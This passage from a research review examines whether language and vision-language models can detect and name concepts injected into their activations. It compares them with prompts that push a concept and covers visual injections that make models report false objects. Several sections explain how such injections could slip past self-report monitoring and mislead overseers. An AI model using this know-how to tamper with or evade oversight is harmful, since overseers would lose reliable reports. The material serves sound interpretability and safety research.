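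When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, or about 75%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to the injected content would make wrong guesses related to it, and that these models instead default to a typical noun.

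The grading weakens that argument. The grader had instructions to count anything related to the injected concept as correct, so the near misses that would count against the hypothesis never appeared among the wrong guesses. But even this generous grading left the rate of correct names low, and three further experiments do not depend on it in the same way:

- The researchers replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.
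- They stopped the injection before the answer began. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the concept far less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
- They counted words. "Apple" appeared after about 12 words on average, and the correct concept after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

Detection and naming therefore seem to be separate steps, in which the model first detects a disturbance and then names either a default noun or whatever the continuing injection pushes it to write. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some evidence against a full separation. In their Qwen model, the prompts that improved detection also tended to improve naming, even though the injection had ended before the question. They found no significant relationship between the two in two larger models.

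The report "I notice an injected thought about an apple" contains two claims with different support: that something disturbed the model's processing, and that the disturbance was about an apple. An overseer should assess them separately, because the model may be right about the disturbance while only guessing that it was about an apple.

### A prompt that pushes a concept

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an experiment with only injections and controls cannot distinguish a model that registers a change to its activations from one that registers an unusual state. They added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they leave the activations unchanged and add about twenty sentences before the usual description of the experiment. For the concept "sushi", the model reads that it is obsessed with sushi, can't stop thinking about it and must find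 a way to mention it in every response.

They injected each concept by adding its vector at the tokens of the final line, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" They used 32 concepts, searched for the layer and strength at which each model did best, and tried two wordings of the instructions. In the two-option version, the model could answer only that the researcher had injected a thought or had not. For three of the five models, the shares of trials in which the model reported an injected thought were as follows.

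| Model | No intervention | Injection | Prompt that pushes a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result most clearly. They made few false reports in control trials and detected a substantial share of injections, but they also classified pushing prompts as injections.

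This mistake is understandable when the model has only two options. If a model reads that it can't stop thinking about sushi, "injected thought" is arguably the closer of the two labels. The text also includes an order to mention sushi, and the model is invited to name a concept only if it reports a thought. The version with a third answer, that the researcher manipulated the prompt, is more informative.

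A model that detects when something is unusual, but has no information about the cause, can do well with two answer options and fail with three. In an example with invented counts, it correctly answers "no" in 96 of 100 control trials and "yes" in 60 of 100 injection trials. It is right in 78% of trials, and 60 of its 64 "yes" answers (94%) are correct. If the test also includes 100 pushing prompts that disturb the model equally often, and a third answer option, the model can only guess whether an injection or a prompt was the cause.

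| What happened (invented counts) | Answers "nothing" | Answers "prompt" | Answers "injection" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt that pushes a concept | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Injection | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The model is right in 156 of 300 trials, or 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. Its whole advantage comes from telling disturbed trials from undisturbed ones. The rows for prompts and injections are identical, so its answer can't be used to tell which of the two took place. When it answers "injection", there was an injection in only 30 of 62 cases, or 48%.

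The real models failed the three-way test in different ways:

- Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance with one wording and chose "injection" too often. With the other, it classified injections as injections 40.2% of the time and as prompt manipulation 37.6%. It classified pushing prompts as controls 55.0% of the time, as prompt manipulation 27.7% and as injections 17.3%.
- Llama-3.1-8B classified injections as injections 28.9% of the time and as prompt manipulation 30.0%. For pushing prompts the figures were 30.9% and 37.1%.
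- Gemma-3-27B guessed on both kinds of intervention.
- Qwen3-32B strongly preferred to answer that nothing had happened.
- Qwen2.5-72B gave that answer for 91.2% of injections and for every pushing prompt with one of the wordings.

When Llama-3.1-70B reported some intervention, it chose "injection" for about 52% of the injections and 38% of the pushing prompts, a slightly better result than the invented model's. The difference may reflect some information about the source, but the evidence is weak because results varied so much between concepts.

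A model can answer this test correctly just by reading the pushing text, which is in plain view. A model that fails may therefore have trouble connecting the text with the numbered options, whether or not it has insight into its activations. The best settings were also very early in the network, at layer 2 of 80 for Llama-3.1-70B, whereas Lindsey's best layer in Opus 4.1 was two thirds of the way through. An injection so close to the input may be unusually hard to tell from a change in the text, although Singh and colleagues searched later layers and found nothing better. They could not test Claude because only Anthropic has access to its activations.

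Failure on this test matters because the two causes call for different responses. Suppose an agent reads a web page that repeatedly promotes a product and then reports that someone has tampered with its activations. An overseer who believed the report would inspect the server and leave the page where the agent could read it again. The agent's "yes" would still be a useful warning that something is wrong, but not a reliable way to identify the source.

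Singh and colleagues treat this question as separate from introspection. A model might represent its own states without information about their causes, or it might name the right cause by recognising some simple signature of an injection. A model that passed the three-way test would be useful to an overseer even if it relied on such a signature.

### The circuit behind a correct "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most detailed reply to the sceptics, tracing how Gemma-3-27B detects an injection at layer 37 of 62. The researchers used transcoders, which break down a layer's computation into features that each tend to be active for a recognisable kind of text.

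Researchers found two groups of features that work in sequence. "Evidence carriers", which come soon after the injection point, become more active as the injection grows stronger, and they suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates are most active when nothing has been injected, and they make the answer "No" more likely. When they are suppressed, the model can report a thought instead of defaulting to "No".

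Interventions on the features support this account. When the researchers reset the main gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from injected trials into ordinary ones, the model falsely reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the features that most strongly promoted a "Yes" answer made no real difference.

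The researchers also tested whether detection depends on a single direction in the activations that promotes a "yes" answer. They subtracted concept B's vector from concept A's, and A's from B's, which gives two opposite vectors. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of them could trigger a report. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both vectors triggered a report in 23.3% of cases.

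The circuit forms when developers train a model to be an assistant. The base version of Gemma reported thoughts in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, the ability to tell the difference appeared at the stage where the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce it.

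These findings are good evidence against a general shift towards answering "yes" in Gemma-3-27B, but they do not establish what the evidence carriers respond to. For an injection of "granite", some carriers are features for geological terms, and others respond to interjections and informal changes of subject. Ordinary text also activates such features, so a prompt focused heavily on granite would presumably activate the geological ones and might then suppress the same gates. Researchers could test this by running Singh and colleagues' pushing prompts through Gemma and recording the gates.

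Singh and colleagues' two-option test already gives some reason to expect that result. In it, Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought far more often after pushing prompts than after injections. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different instructions and layers. Still, a model with a circuit for detecting injections can give the same report when the cause is text.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

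A model can also deny an injection that it detected in earlier layers. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen model, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in trials where their larger models denied an injection. On unrelated questions, injection tended to make "no" more likely inside the network, so a general shift towards "yes" does not explain the high probability.

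Part of the suppression may come from training models to refuse requests and to deny having inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%.

A hidden signal could still indicate only that something is unusual, as one of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' comparisons suggests. In some trials they told the model that they had injected a concept into its activations, and in others they told it, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights to favour a concept. Both prompts included the same document about AI introspection. Average accuracy on injected and ordinary trials was 70% with the true description and 84% with the false one. If the model had detected a change to its activations in particular, it should have denied the fine-tuning.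 The researchers conclude that it cannot determine the precise nature of the intervention, and they say they have not tested whether it can tell an injection from a manipulated input.

Ferrara's experiments show that a strong internal state may produce almost no report. He used a vector that other researchers had built from sentences describing pain, with related content such as fear and sadness subtracted. He added it to three models while they read ordinary tasks and wrote their answers. In a new turn, he asked whether anything had changed and offered five choices: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

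He compared each report with one from a text-only control, in which the model reread its altered answer without the vector. This tested whether the model could have inferred the state from its own words. In 106 of 108 conditions with the two smaller models, no trial gave a correct report that the text-only control missed. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials.

A simple classifier could still distinguish pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy from the activations just before the report. The vector also affected the model's choices. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain vector and 16–29% under the sadness vector.

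The label "pain" may not fit this vector well. When Llama-3.1-8B completed sentences ending in "I feel:" with the vector applied, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but no words for physical pain. A model might therefore have had reason to avoid the option "pain", but that would not explain why the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B answered in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed.

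In another set of trials, Ferrara kept the vector active during both the question and the answer. As a control, he asked the steered model to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. At the higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of the passage. When it found pain in the neutral passage, it was reporting internally caused content as a property of its input. Many of these answers had broken down into emotional prose and were classified by another model, so they may reflect the vector's general effect on the writing more than any judgement about the text. But a model's report about itself is hardly informative if the model names the same state just as often when describing something else.

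### Training a model to report injections

Training can eliminate most failures to report an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a single trained vector that stays in the network at all times and makes Gemma readier to report what it detects. Trained on 400 concepts and tested on 100 others, the vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points without any false reports. The paper also describes work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect injections. Their highest detection rate for concepts absent from the training data was 95.5%, again with no false reports, and their highest rate of naming the concept was 71.2%.

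High scores like these show that the network contains enough information to separate injected trials from ordinary ones, but not which information a trained model uses. If the training examples include only injections and controls, the model can learn to rely on any signal that differs between them. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the residual-stream vector exceeds a certain length. If injections usually lengthen the vector, the rule will be very accurate in the experiment. But it would also report an injection when ordinary text produced a long vector, and it would miss an injection that left the length unchanged. Both cases are easy to construct, and testing them would show whether a report depends on the intervention or only on the vector's length.

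*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the length of a concept's vector did not explain which concepts Gemma detected. This makes it less likely that Gemma used vector length as a shortcut before the extra training, but it could have used many other signals.

Ferrara trained a small add-on to report the states he injected, and it was right on every held-out task, although the visible text was the same in all conditions. But when he trained one on some states and tested it on others, it correctly named the new ones in only 0–6% of cases. It often reported that nothing was there or named a similar state from training. Ferrara writes that Fonseca Rivera and Africa likewise found that detection carries over to new concepts only when their vectors lie close to those used in training. A monitor with this limitation could miss an attacker's vector because it pointed in an unfamiliar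 direction.

None of the replies yet answers the three-way result. Singh and colleagues expect that researchers could train a model to distinguish injections from pushing prompts, but the model might succeed on the trained examples by learning another shortcut. A stricter test would introduce pushing prompts only after training and match them with the injections by how much they disturb the model's output. If the model then reported the injections and correctly said that the prompts involved none, a general sense that something was unusual could no longer explain its answers.

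## Asking vision-language models what they see and what was injected

When a model is shown a picture, anyone can check whether an injected concept appears in it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used this to test directly whether models distinguish injected content from what they see. They showed six vision-language models a picture, injected a concept that was usually absent from it, and asked about both the picture and the injected concept on the same trial.

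### What happens on one trial

The prompt explains that a researcher injects "thoughts" into the model on some trials and not on others. It adds, "An injected thought is separate from the image you are shown." The model then fills in three fields and writes nothing else:

- SEEN names the picture's main object in a single word, or states that there is none.
- INJECTED says whether the model noticed an injection.
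- THOUGHT gives the injected concept in a single word, if the model reports one.

In one trial, the picture showed a laptop and the researchers injected "airplane". Gemma-3-27B filled in the fields with "laptop", "yes" and "airplane", so it got both the contents and their sources right.

The researchers combined pictures and injections in five ways:

- No injection, with a neutral picture or a picture of one of the concepts. Any "yes" is a false alarm.
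- A concept injected while the model answers, with a uniform gray image. There is no object to see.
- The same injection with a picture of an unrelated object, called a conflict trial.
- A concept injected at the token positions that hold the picture.
- A random vector of the same relative strength.

Injecting during the answer means adding the concept's vector at the few tokens that open the model's turn and at every token the model writes. By the time the injection starts, the model has already processed the picture and the question without the concept.

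The rule h ← h + α‖h‖v̂ makes the added vector's length a fraction α of the activation's length, however long the original concept vector was. If an activation has length 50 and α is 0.2, the added vector has length 10. If the two are at right angles, as unrelated directions in such a large space nearly are, the sum has a length of about 51 and points about 11 degrees away from the original activation. Doubling α to 0.4 increases the angle to about 22 degrees. Activations in Gemma-3-27B are much longer, averaging about 51,600 at layer 37. There, α = 0.2 adds roughly two and a half times the raw concept vector, which is within the range of strengths that worked for Lindsey.

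The 150 concepts are all things one can photograph, such as a dog, a volcano or a saxophone. An answer counts as a match if a small language model rates it closer in meaning to the injected concept than to any of the other 149. This test is lenient enough to accept "loyalty" for "dog", so the researchers also count exact word matches. Exact matching agreed closely with the labels a person gave to 307 answers without seeing the automatic scores.

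### One model that names what was injected

Gemma-3-27B was shown a blank gray image while a concept was injected at layer 37 with α = 0.2. It reported an injection on 67 of 150 trials (44.7%) and made a clean identification on 52 (34.7%). On 34 trials (22.7%), it named the injected concept as the visible object.

In at least 19 of the 34 trials where the model claimed to see the concept, it reported no injection. None of those 34 trials were among the 52 clean identifications, because a clean identification rules out naming the concept as visible. Only 15 trials outside the 52 contained a report of an injection, so at most 15 of the 34 did.

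The controls support the 52 successes. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in only three of the 972 trials that had none, and it never reported one after a random vector. The steering-only baseline uses a prompt that doesn't mention injected thoughts and asks for the main object and the first word that comes to mind. With that prompt, the same injection led the model to write the exact concept word in 5 of 150 trials, compared with 47 in the main task.

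The researchers chose the injection layer and strength using 50 concepts, then tested them on the other 100. The rate of clean identification was 38% on the first set and 33% on the second, so choosing the best setting inflated the result only slightly. The correct names show that information about the concept reached the answer. The "yes" is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B often classifies prompts that push a concept as injections, and this experiment did not include such prompts.

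None of the other five models named injected concepts more often than its steering-only baseline. The table gives percentages for trials with a gray image, using each model's best layer and strength.

| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the exact concept, without reporting it as visible | Names it under the steering-only prompt | Reports it as visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
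| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (50 concepts) | 28.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 5.3 | Did not follow the prompt | 48.7 |

Qwen3.5-4B wrote the injected concept on about a fifth of trials when prompted for any word, but almost never when prompted for an injected thought. The vector evidently influenced the model's words even though the model almost never reported it. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, named the concept as visible on almost half of the trials.

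It is unclear why Gemma-3-27B does better. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is larger but uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. The researchers tested no frontier models, and outsiders can't access the activations of the strongest ones. The more detailed experiments used only Gemma-3-27B, and other models may behave differently.

### What turns a thought into a sight

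A stronger injection makes the model more likely to report the concept as visible. With a gray image, Gemma-3-27B never named the concept as visible at α = 0.1, and usually didn't detect the injection either. It named the concept as visible on 22.7% of trials at 0.2 and on 51% at 0.4. This resembles the human result with vivid imagery, but it may have the same simpler explanation as the speck of dust case. A strong vector may just make the concept word more likely, so that the model writes it in SEEN, the first field that takes a noun.

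Changes to the prompt show that field order cannot be the whole explanation. The table compares prompt versions with the same injection at layer 37 and α = 0.2.

| Prompt | Clean identification | Concept reported as visible |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| With a statement that most trials have no injection | 20.7% | 24.7% |
| Without the sentence that separates thoughts from the image | 10.0% | 65% |
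| INJECTED and THOUGHT before SEEN | 0% | 17.3% |
| Lindsey's introduction, adapted for images | 0% | 52% |

When SEEN came last, the model denied an injection on all 150 trials, but on 26 of them it then named the injected concept as the visible object. Making the model write up to 11 tokens under injection before the INJECTED field did not help either, as clean identification reached only 0.7%.

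Without the sentence about thoughts being separate from the image, visible reports nearly tripled, from 22.7% to 65%. Lindsey's introduction also lacks that sentence, which may be why it produced so many visible reports. An agent at work receives no such sentence either, so 65% is probably a better guide than 22.7% to what would happen in practice, if an injection of this kind ever occurred there.

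Starting the injection earlier, just before the question as Lindsey had done, instead lowered visible reports to 6.0% and clean identification to 28.0%. The same concept at the same strength can therefore be reported as visible in one trial in four or one in seventeen, depending on when the injection starts.

### What a real object in view does

In conflict trials, Gemma-3-27B usually named the real object correctly but missed the injection. Reports of an injection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and clean identification fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, or 4 of 150 trials. Photographs had the same effect. The researchers used 108 pictures from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs, covering 36 of their concepts. The model cleanly identified those concepts in 41.7% of trials with a gray image and 1.9% with a photograph of something else.

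Most deployed vision models process images of real scenes, so the gray-image result is weak evidence of whether they would notice an injection. The loss with an object in view depends on the layer, though. At layer 33, Gemma-3-27B reported about as many injections with an object in view as without one, and it correctly identified both the object and the injected thought on about 9% of trials. Identification at that layer was weaker overall, but it was less sensitive to the picture and, except with Lindsey's introduction, to the wording.

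When the picture showed the same thing that the researchers injected, the model almost always reported seeing it. At layer 37, the model also reported the injected content as a thought on only about 1% of trials. This case is the hardest for an overseer to notice, because the report they see is true and gives them no reason to look further.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, clean identification rose from 6.7% with a gray image to 16.0% with an unrelated object in view. One possible reason is that the real object filled the SEEN field, so the injected concept could appear only in the THOUGHT field. The score would then rise even if the model were no better at judging sources. LLaVA also reported injections on 28 of 151 trials without one, all of them with pictures of objects, so some of the increase may come from a tendency to say "yes" when the image shows an object.

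A picture can also keep an injected concept from changing a model's judgement. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues repeated Lindsey's prefill test with pictures. They showed the model a picture, wrote its answer for it, and asked whether it had intended that answer. When the answer was a word unrelated to the picture, Gemma-3-27B said 99% of the time that it had not intended it. Injecting that word's concept beforehand made the model accept the word on at most 1.3% of trials, whereas in Lindsey's text experiments a similar injection often changed the judgement. The model could compare the word with the picture, so it may not have needed to use its earlier activations.

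### Visible objects reported as injected thoughts

Vision-language models can make the reverse error when they are shown an ordinary picture and asked about injected thoughts. With a reworded prompt that described the experiment as a test of self-monitoring, Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought for 93% of the concept pictures, although nobody had injected anything. For a picture of a dog, it reported the thought "loyalty". InternVL3.5-8B made the same error with the standard prompt on 150 of 151 trials, reporting thoughts such as "ripe" for an apple and "happy" for a dog.

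As with the apple and "temptation", the model may really have made the association, but no experimenter had inserted it. The pushing prompts produced the same confusion in text. The model has content beyond a plain description of its input, and the question includes a label for it, "injected thought".

InternVL3.5-8B gave no false alarms with a gray image, but it reports an injection for nearly every picture of an object. Its reports would have looked trustworthy in a study that used only blank controls, which is why false alarms need testing with real pictures. In conflict trials at one later layer, the model appeared to identify up to 44% of injected concepts, but the researchers do not count this as introspection because of the false alarms on object pictures.

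### Concepts that enter through the picture

To insert a concept where the picture is, the researchers needed a vector derived from a picture of the concept rather than, as is usual, from the word for it. They averaged the activations at the 256 image positions while the model processed the picture, then subtracted the average for all the concept pictures. Adding the resulting "pizza" vector at the image positions made Gemma-3-27B describe pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

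The table shows selected results for a gray image, including the earlier injection during the answer for comparison.

| Where the vector enters | Vector | α | Concept reported as visible | Injection reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, layer 26 | Visual | 1.0 | 43.3% | 0% |
| Image positions, before the first language layer | Visual | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Image positions, layer 5 | Visual | 0.4 | 62.0% | 0% |
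| Image positions, layer 21 | Visual | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% |
| Image positions, layer 21 | Random | 0.8 | 0% | 46.0% |
| Answer positions, layer 37 | From the word | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% |

The model almost always reported a visual concept injected at the image positions as something it saw. It reported an injection on at most 2% of trials at layer 21 and never at the other layers. Strong random vectors at the same positions led it to report injections on up to 46% of trials. The model can therefore react to a disturbance at the image positions, but it does not seem to treat a meaningful concept as one. A monitor that relied on the model to report tampering would miss a convincing false object, even if it caught some noise.

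Whether the model has made a mistake depends on how early the concept is injected. Injecting a visual vector inside the encoder is much like swapping the photograph. The language model never receives the unaltered picture, so it makes no error about the source when it describes what it did receive. When the concept is injected at layer 21 of the language model, the original picture has already passed through 20 layers, and the text positions have had some opportunity to draw information from it. The model might in principle notice a mismatch, but it hardly ever reported one in these trials.

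The rows of the table also differ in layer, strength and kind of vector, so position may not be the only cause of the difference. When the researchers added visual vectors at the answer positions instead, the model identified only 6.7% of them as thoughts at layer 29 and 4.7% at layer 37. Visual vectors can therefore lead to thought reports, but far less often than word-derived vectors do at layer 37.

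Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, had already shown that injected objects can blend naturally into a model's description of an image. They made vectors for LLaVA-Next, an open vision-language model, by subtracting the average image activations for one class of object from those for another. When they added the vector for "pizza" to a photograph of hay bales on a farm, the model described a picnic. With a different vector, it described a photograph of two lions as two people in lion costumes at medium strength, and as two people with backpacks at a higher strength. When they added a feature for water to a picture of a cannon on dry land, the model described a moat. In each case the model kept part of the real scene and fitted the new content to it, so a reader without the photograph would find nothing odd in the description.

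Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, swapped one property for another in a model's image tokens. To change red to blue, they measured how much "red" each token contained, removed that amount, and added the same amount of "blue". A token with 6 units of red loses them and gains 6 units of blue, and a token with no red is unchanged. They made the vectors for these properties from drawings of coloured shapes and tested them on 60 photographs. In three models, the swap changed the reported colour to the intended one in 85–96% of attempts.

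They also tried to turn one coloured shape into another, such as a red square into a blue triangle. An attempt counted as a success only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly. The same kind of vector succeeded 78% of the time in a Qwen model, 75% in Gemma-3-12B and 36% in an InternVL model.

These swaps take place where the encoder's output enters the language model. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues could not make Gemma-3-27B see anything in a gray image by intervening at the same point. Replacing a property that is already present may be easier than adding an object to an empty scene, but the studies also differ in model, vector and strength. The swap would be more useful to an attacker who wanted a false report, because it leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

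### Why the vector for a word fails at image positions

Vectors derived from words had no such effect at image positions. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added them there in Gemma-3-27B, the model never named the concept, as either a sight or a thought, at any layer or strength they tried. With strong word vectors, the model reported an injection on 50% of trials, but it did so on 49% with random vectors. In these trials it often claimed to see a cat and then gave a matching thought, such as "curiosity". Rajaram and colleagues likewise found that vectors derived from text steered LLaVA-Next's image positions no better than random vectors did.

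This is surprising, because words and pictures share some structure inside these models. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" and adjusted the pixels of a gray image until its activations pointed in a similar direction. Another model, GPT-5, was then asked what the image showed, with the category as a hint. With vectors from layer 1 of Gemma 3 4B, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals. Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma's 34 layers and recovered only partly in later ones. InternVL3 8B, tested only on animals, showed no such fall.

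The two findings are compatible. Wybitul's team could search through millions of possible pictures for one that matched the word, while an injection uses the word's vector as it is. In Gemma-3-27B, visual vectors and word vectors match poorly in the layers that matter. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues searched for the word vector most similar to each concept's visual vector. At layer 13, it was the vector for the same concept only 4% of the time, though chance would give 0.7%. The figure rose to 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53, but by then the answer depends little on the image positions. Rajaram and colleagues offer the same explanation for LLaVA-Next, where erasing the activations at the image positions after layer 12 hardly affected how coherent the descriptions were. However, a description can stay coherent while losing accuracy, so that measure may put the cut-off too early.

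Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took a vector for "red" from a text-only model and added it at the image positions of PaliGemma2-10B, a vision-language model built on that text model. The picture was plain yellow-orange. As they increased the vector's strength, the most likely colour word changed to "orange" and then to "red". Shifting a colour to one of its neighbours is a smaller change than making a dog appear in a blank picture, but the result shows that word vectors don't always fail as they did in Gemma-3-27B.

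Models that generate both text and pictures may share more between the two. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three such models in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. In one of them, UniAR, a vector made from text had 84% as much effect on generated pictures as a vector made from pictures, and a vector made from pictures had 74% as much effect on generated text as a vector made from text. They added these vectors to what the model was producing, not to a picture it was reading, so they did not directly test whether an injection can make a model report seeing something that isn't there. Still, their results suggest that testing only text vectors on one type of model could underestimate how easily an injection can alter what another type reports.

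### Withheld reports and misattributed ones

Gemma-3-27B could fail to report an injected thought for at least two reasons. The concept may be available to the model but missing from the report, or the model may have reported it as part of the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to separate these cases by intervening again at layer 45, after the injection at layer 37.

They first injected 75 of the concepts and stopped the model just before its "yes" or "no". They divided the trials according to how strongly the model leaned towards "yes", and subtracted the average activation of the lower half from that of the upper half. Since every trial included an injection, the resulting "report direction" reflects how ready the model was to report one. They then added it while the model answered about the other 75 concepts. Its effect depended on the prompt:

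- With INJECTED asked first, the model had reported no injections. It now reported one on 80% of trials and made a clean identification on 38.7%, or 29 of 75.
- With Lindsey's introduction, "yes" answers rose to 39%, but clean identification reached only 2.7%, or 2 of 75. The model still named the concept as visible on 49% of trials.
- With the standard prompt, the main effect was false alarms. The model reported thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness" for 83% of neutral pictures with no injection.

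The researchers call the first pattern a closed report gate, meaning that the concept was available but something later in the network kept it out of the answer. They describe the second as consistent with source misattribution, because making the model more likely to report an injection did not stop it from naming the concept as something it saw. The false alarms in the third case show that the report direction does not itself supply the right concept.

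The evidence for a closed gate could have another explanation. Once the model has written "yes", it has to put some word in the THOUGHT field, and the injected vector is still pushing it towards the concept. The low steering-only baseline counts against this explanation but does not rule it out, because in that prompt the model has not already claimed to have a thought. Stopping the injection before the THOUGHT field would be a better test. The check for false alarms was also small, with one false alarm on 12 neutral pictures. Even so, the idea of a gate agrees with *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which concludes that text models process information about their internal state and regulate its expression before they answer.

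The second diagnostic intervention concerns conflict trials, where a real object in view nearly eliminates correct thought reports. The researchers replaced the activations at all 256 image positions with those of a gray image from a chosen layer onward. The real picture could then influence the rest of the network only through the earlier layers.

Replacing the picture starting at layer 5 or 15 restored clean identification to about 33%, almost the rate for a gray image. Replacing it starting at layer 25 or later left the rate below 3%. The information that suppresses thought reports therefore seems to move out of the image positions between layers 15 and 25.

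With the late replacements, the model also named the injected concept as the visible object on 69–77% of trials, far more often than when the image was gray from the start. The researchers suggest that the early layers had already registered that something was visible, and the injected concept then determined what the model took it to be. They did not measure any such representation directly. If they are right, the model stops reporting the concept as a thought in these trials because it describes it as part of the picture instead, and making the model more willing to admit injections would not alone restore the thought reports.

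The range from layer 15 to layer 25 may not apply to other questions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced how visual information reaches the answer in three smaller models. The information passed through the words of the question first when the question was about how objects relate to each other, but not when it was about recognising an object. An agent that reports where things are in a scene might therefore be open to interference at different points from one that lists them.

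Researchers can also change which source a model reports from without adding an object. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, gave models a picture with a caption that described something else, and asked for the content of one or the other. They then trained a pair of vectors to make the model answer from the wrong one. They scored the result from 1, when the model always uses the source it was asked about, to −1, when it always uses the other. Adding the vectors in the early and middle layers, at the tokens that mark where the picture and the caption begin, brought Qwen2.5-VL-32B close to −1, so it was presenting text from the caption as the content of the picture. The vectors had less effect in later layers, which fits the evidence from Gemma-3-27B that a model determines fairly early in its layers what it has seen.

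### Captions and yes-or-no questions

All of these tests use prompts that mention injected thoughts or ask about sources. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested what happens in ordinary use. For each of their 108 photographs, they chose a concept not among its labels and injected it while Gemma-3-27B either wrote a one-sentence caption or answered whether that object was in the image.

Without an injection, no captions mentioned the absent object. Injecting the object's visual vector at the image positions in layer 21 led the model to mention it in 87% of captions, or about 94 of the 108. Injecting the word's vector during the answer had less effect, with mentions in 5% of captions at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4. Random vectors and vectors for other concepts never led the model to mention the absent object.

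Injection had much less effect on the model's answers to direct questions. Asked whether the absent object was in the photograph, the model said "yes" for 7% of photographs without an injection and 12–19% with one. Injecting random vectors or unrelated concepts caused similar increases, so the change was not specific to the injected object. The model said "yes" for 96% of the objects that were present, so a general reluctance to say "yes" does not explain the low rates.

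A test that uses only direct questions would therefore miss most of the damage. The result also suggests that a direct question could expose many false captions. However, the researchers asked for captions and answers in separate prompts. A model that has just written a caption falsely mentioning a dog might also say there is one when asked.

The same gap exists without injection. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs. One description mentioned a clock, but when the researchers asked whether there was a clock, the model correctly answered no. They asked the same question about every object the model had invented and deleted those for which it answered no. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 49% to 36%, and the share of mentioned objects that were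 invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. Chen's team suggests that a specific question reduces the influence of likely wording, which dominates when a model writes freely.

Those figures imply that LLaVA denied only about two in five of its invented objects and confirmed the rest. Gemma-3-27B rejected the injected object for more than 80% of photographs. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a model may confirm its own hallucinations more often than injected objects when asked directly. Chen and her colleagues also applied the check only to objects they already knew to be false, so their results overstate how well it would work in practice. If it were used on every object in a caption, it would delete some real ones too.

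Savietto and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on whether natural hallucinations arise in the same way as injected ones, which is still an open question. They asked models whether a picture of many shapes contained a particular one, such as a purple heart. When it did not, the models said "yes" more often if the picture contained similar things, such as a purple star and a blue heart. Accuracy was lower when the internal vectors for the target and its closest rival overlapped more, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.88. These correlations use averages over groups of trials, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would on single trials. The vectors also came from other pictures, and the researchers did not check whether the activations contained a "purple heart" on the trials where a model claimed to see one.

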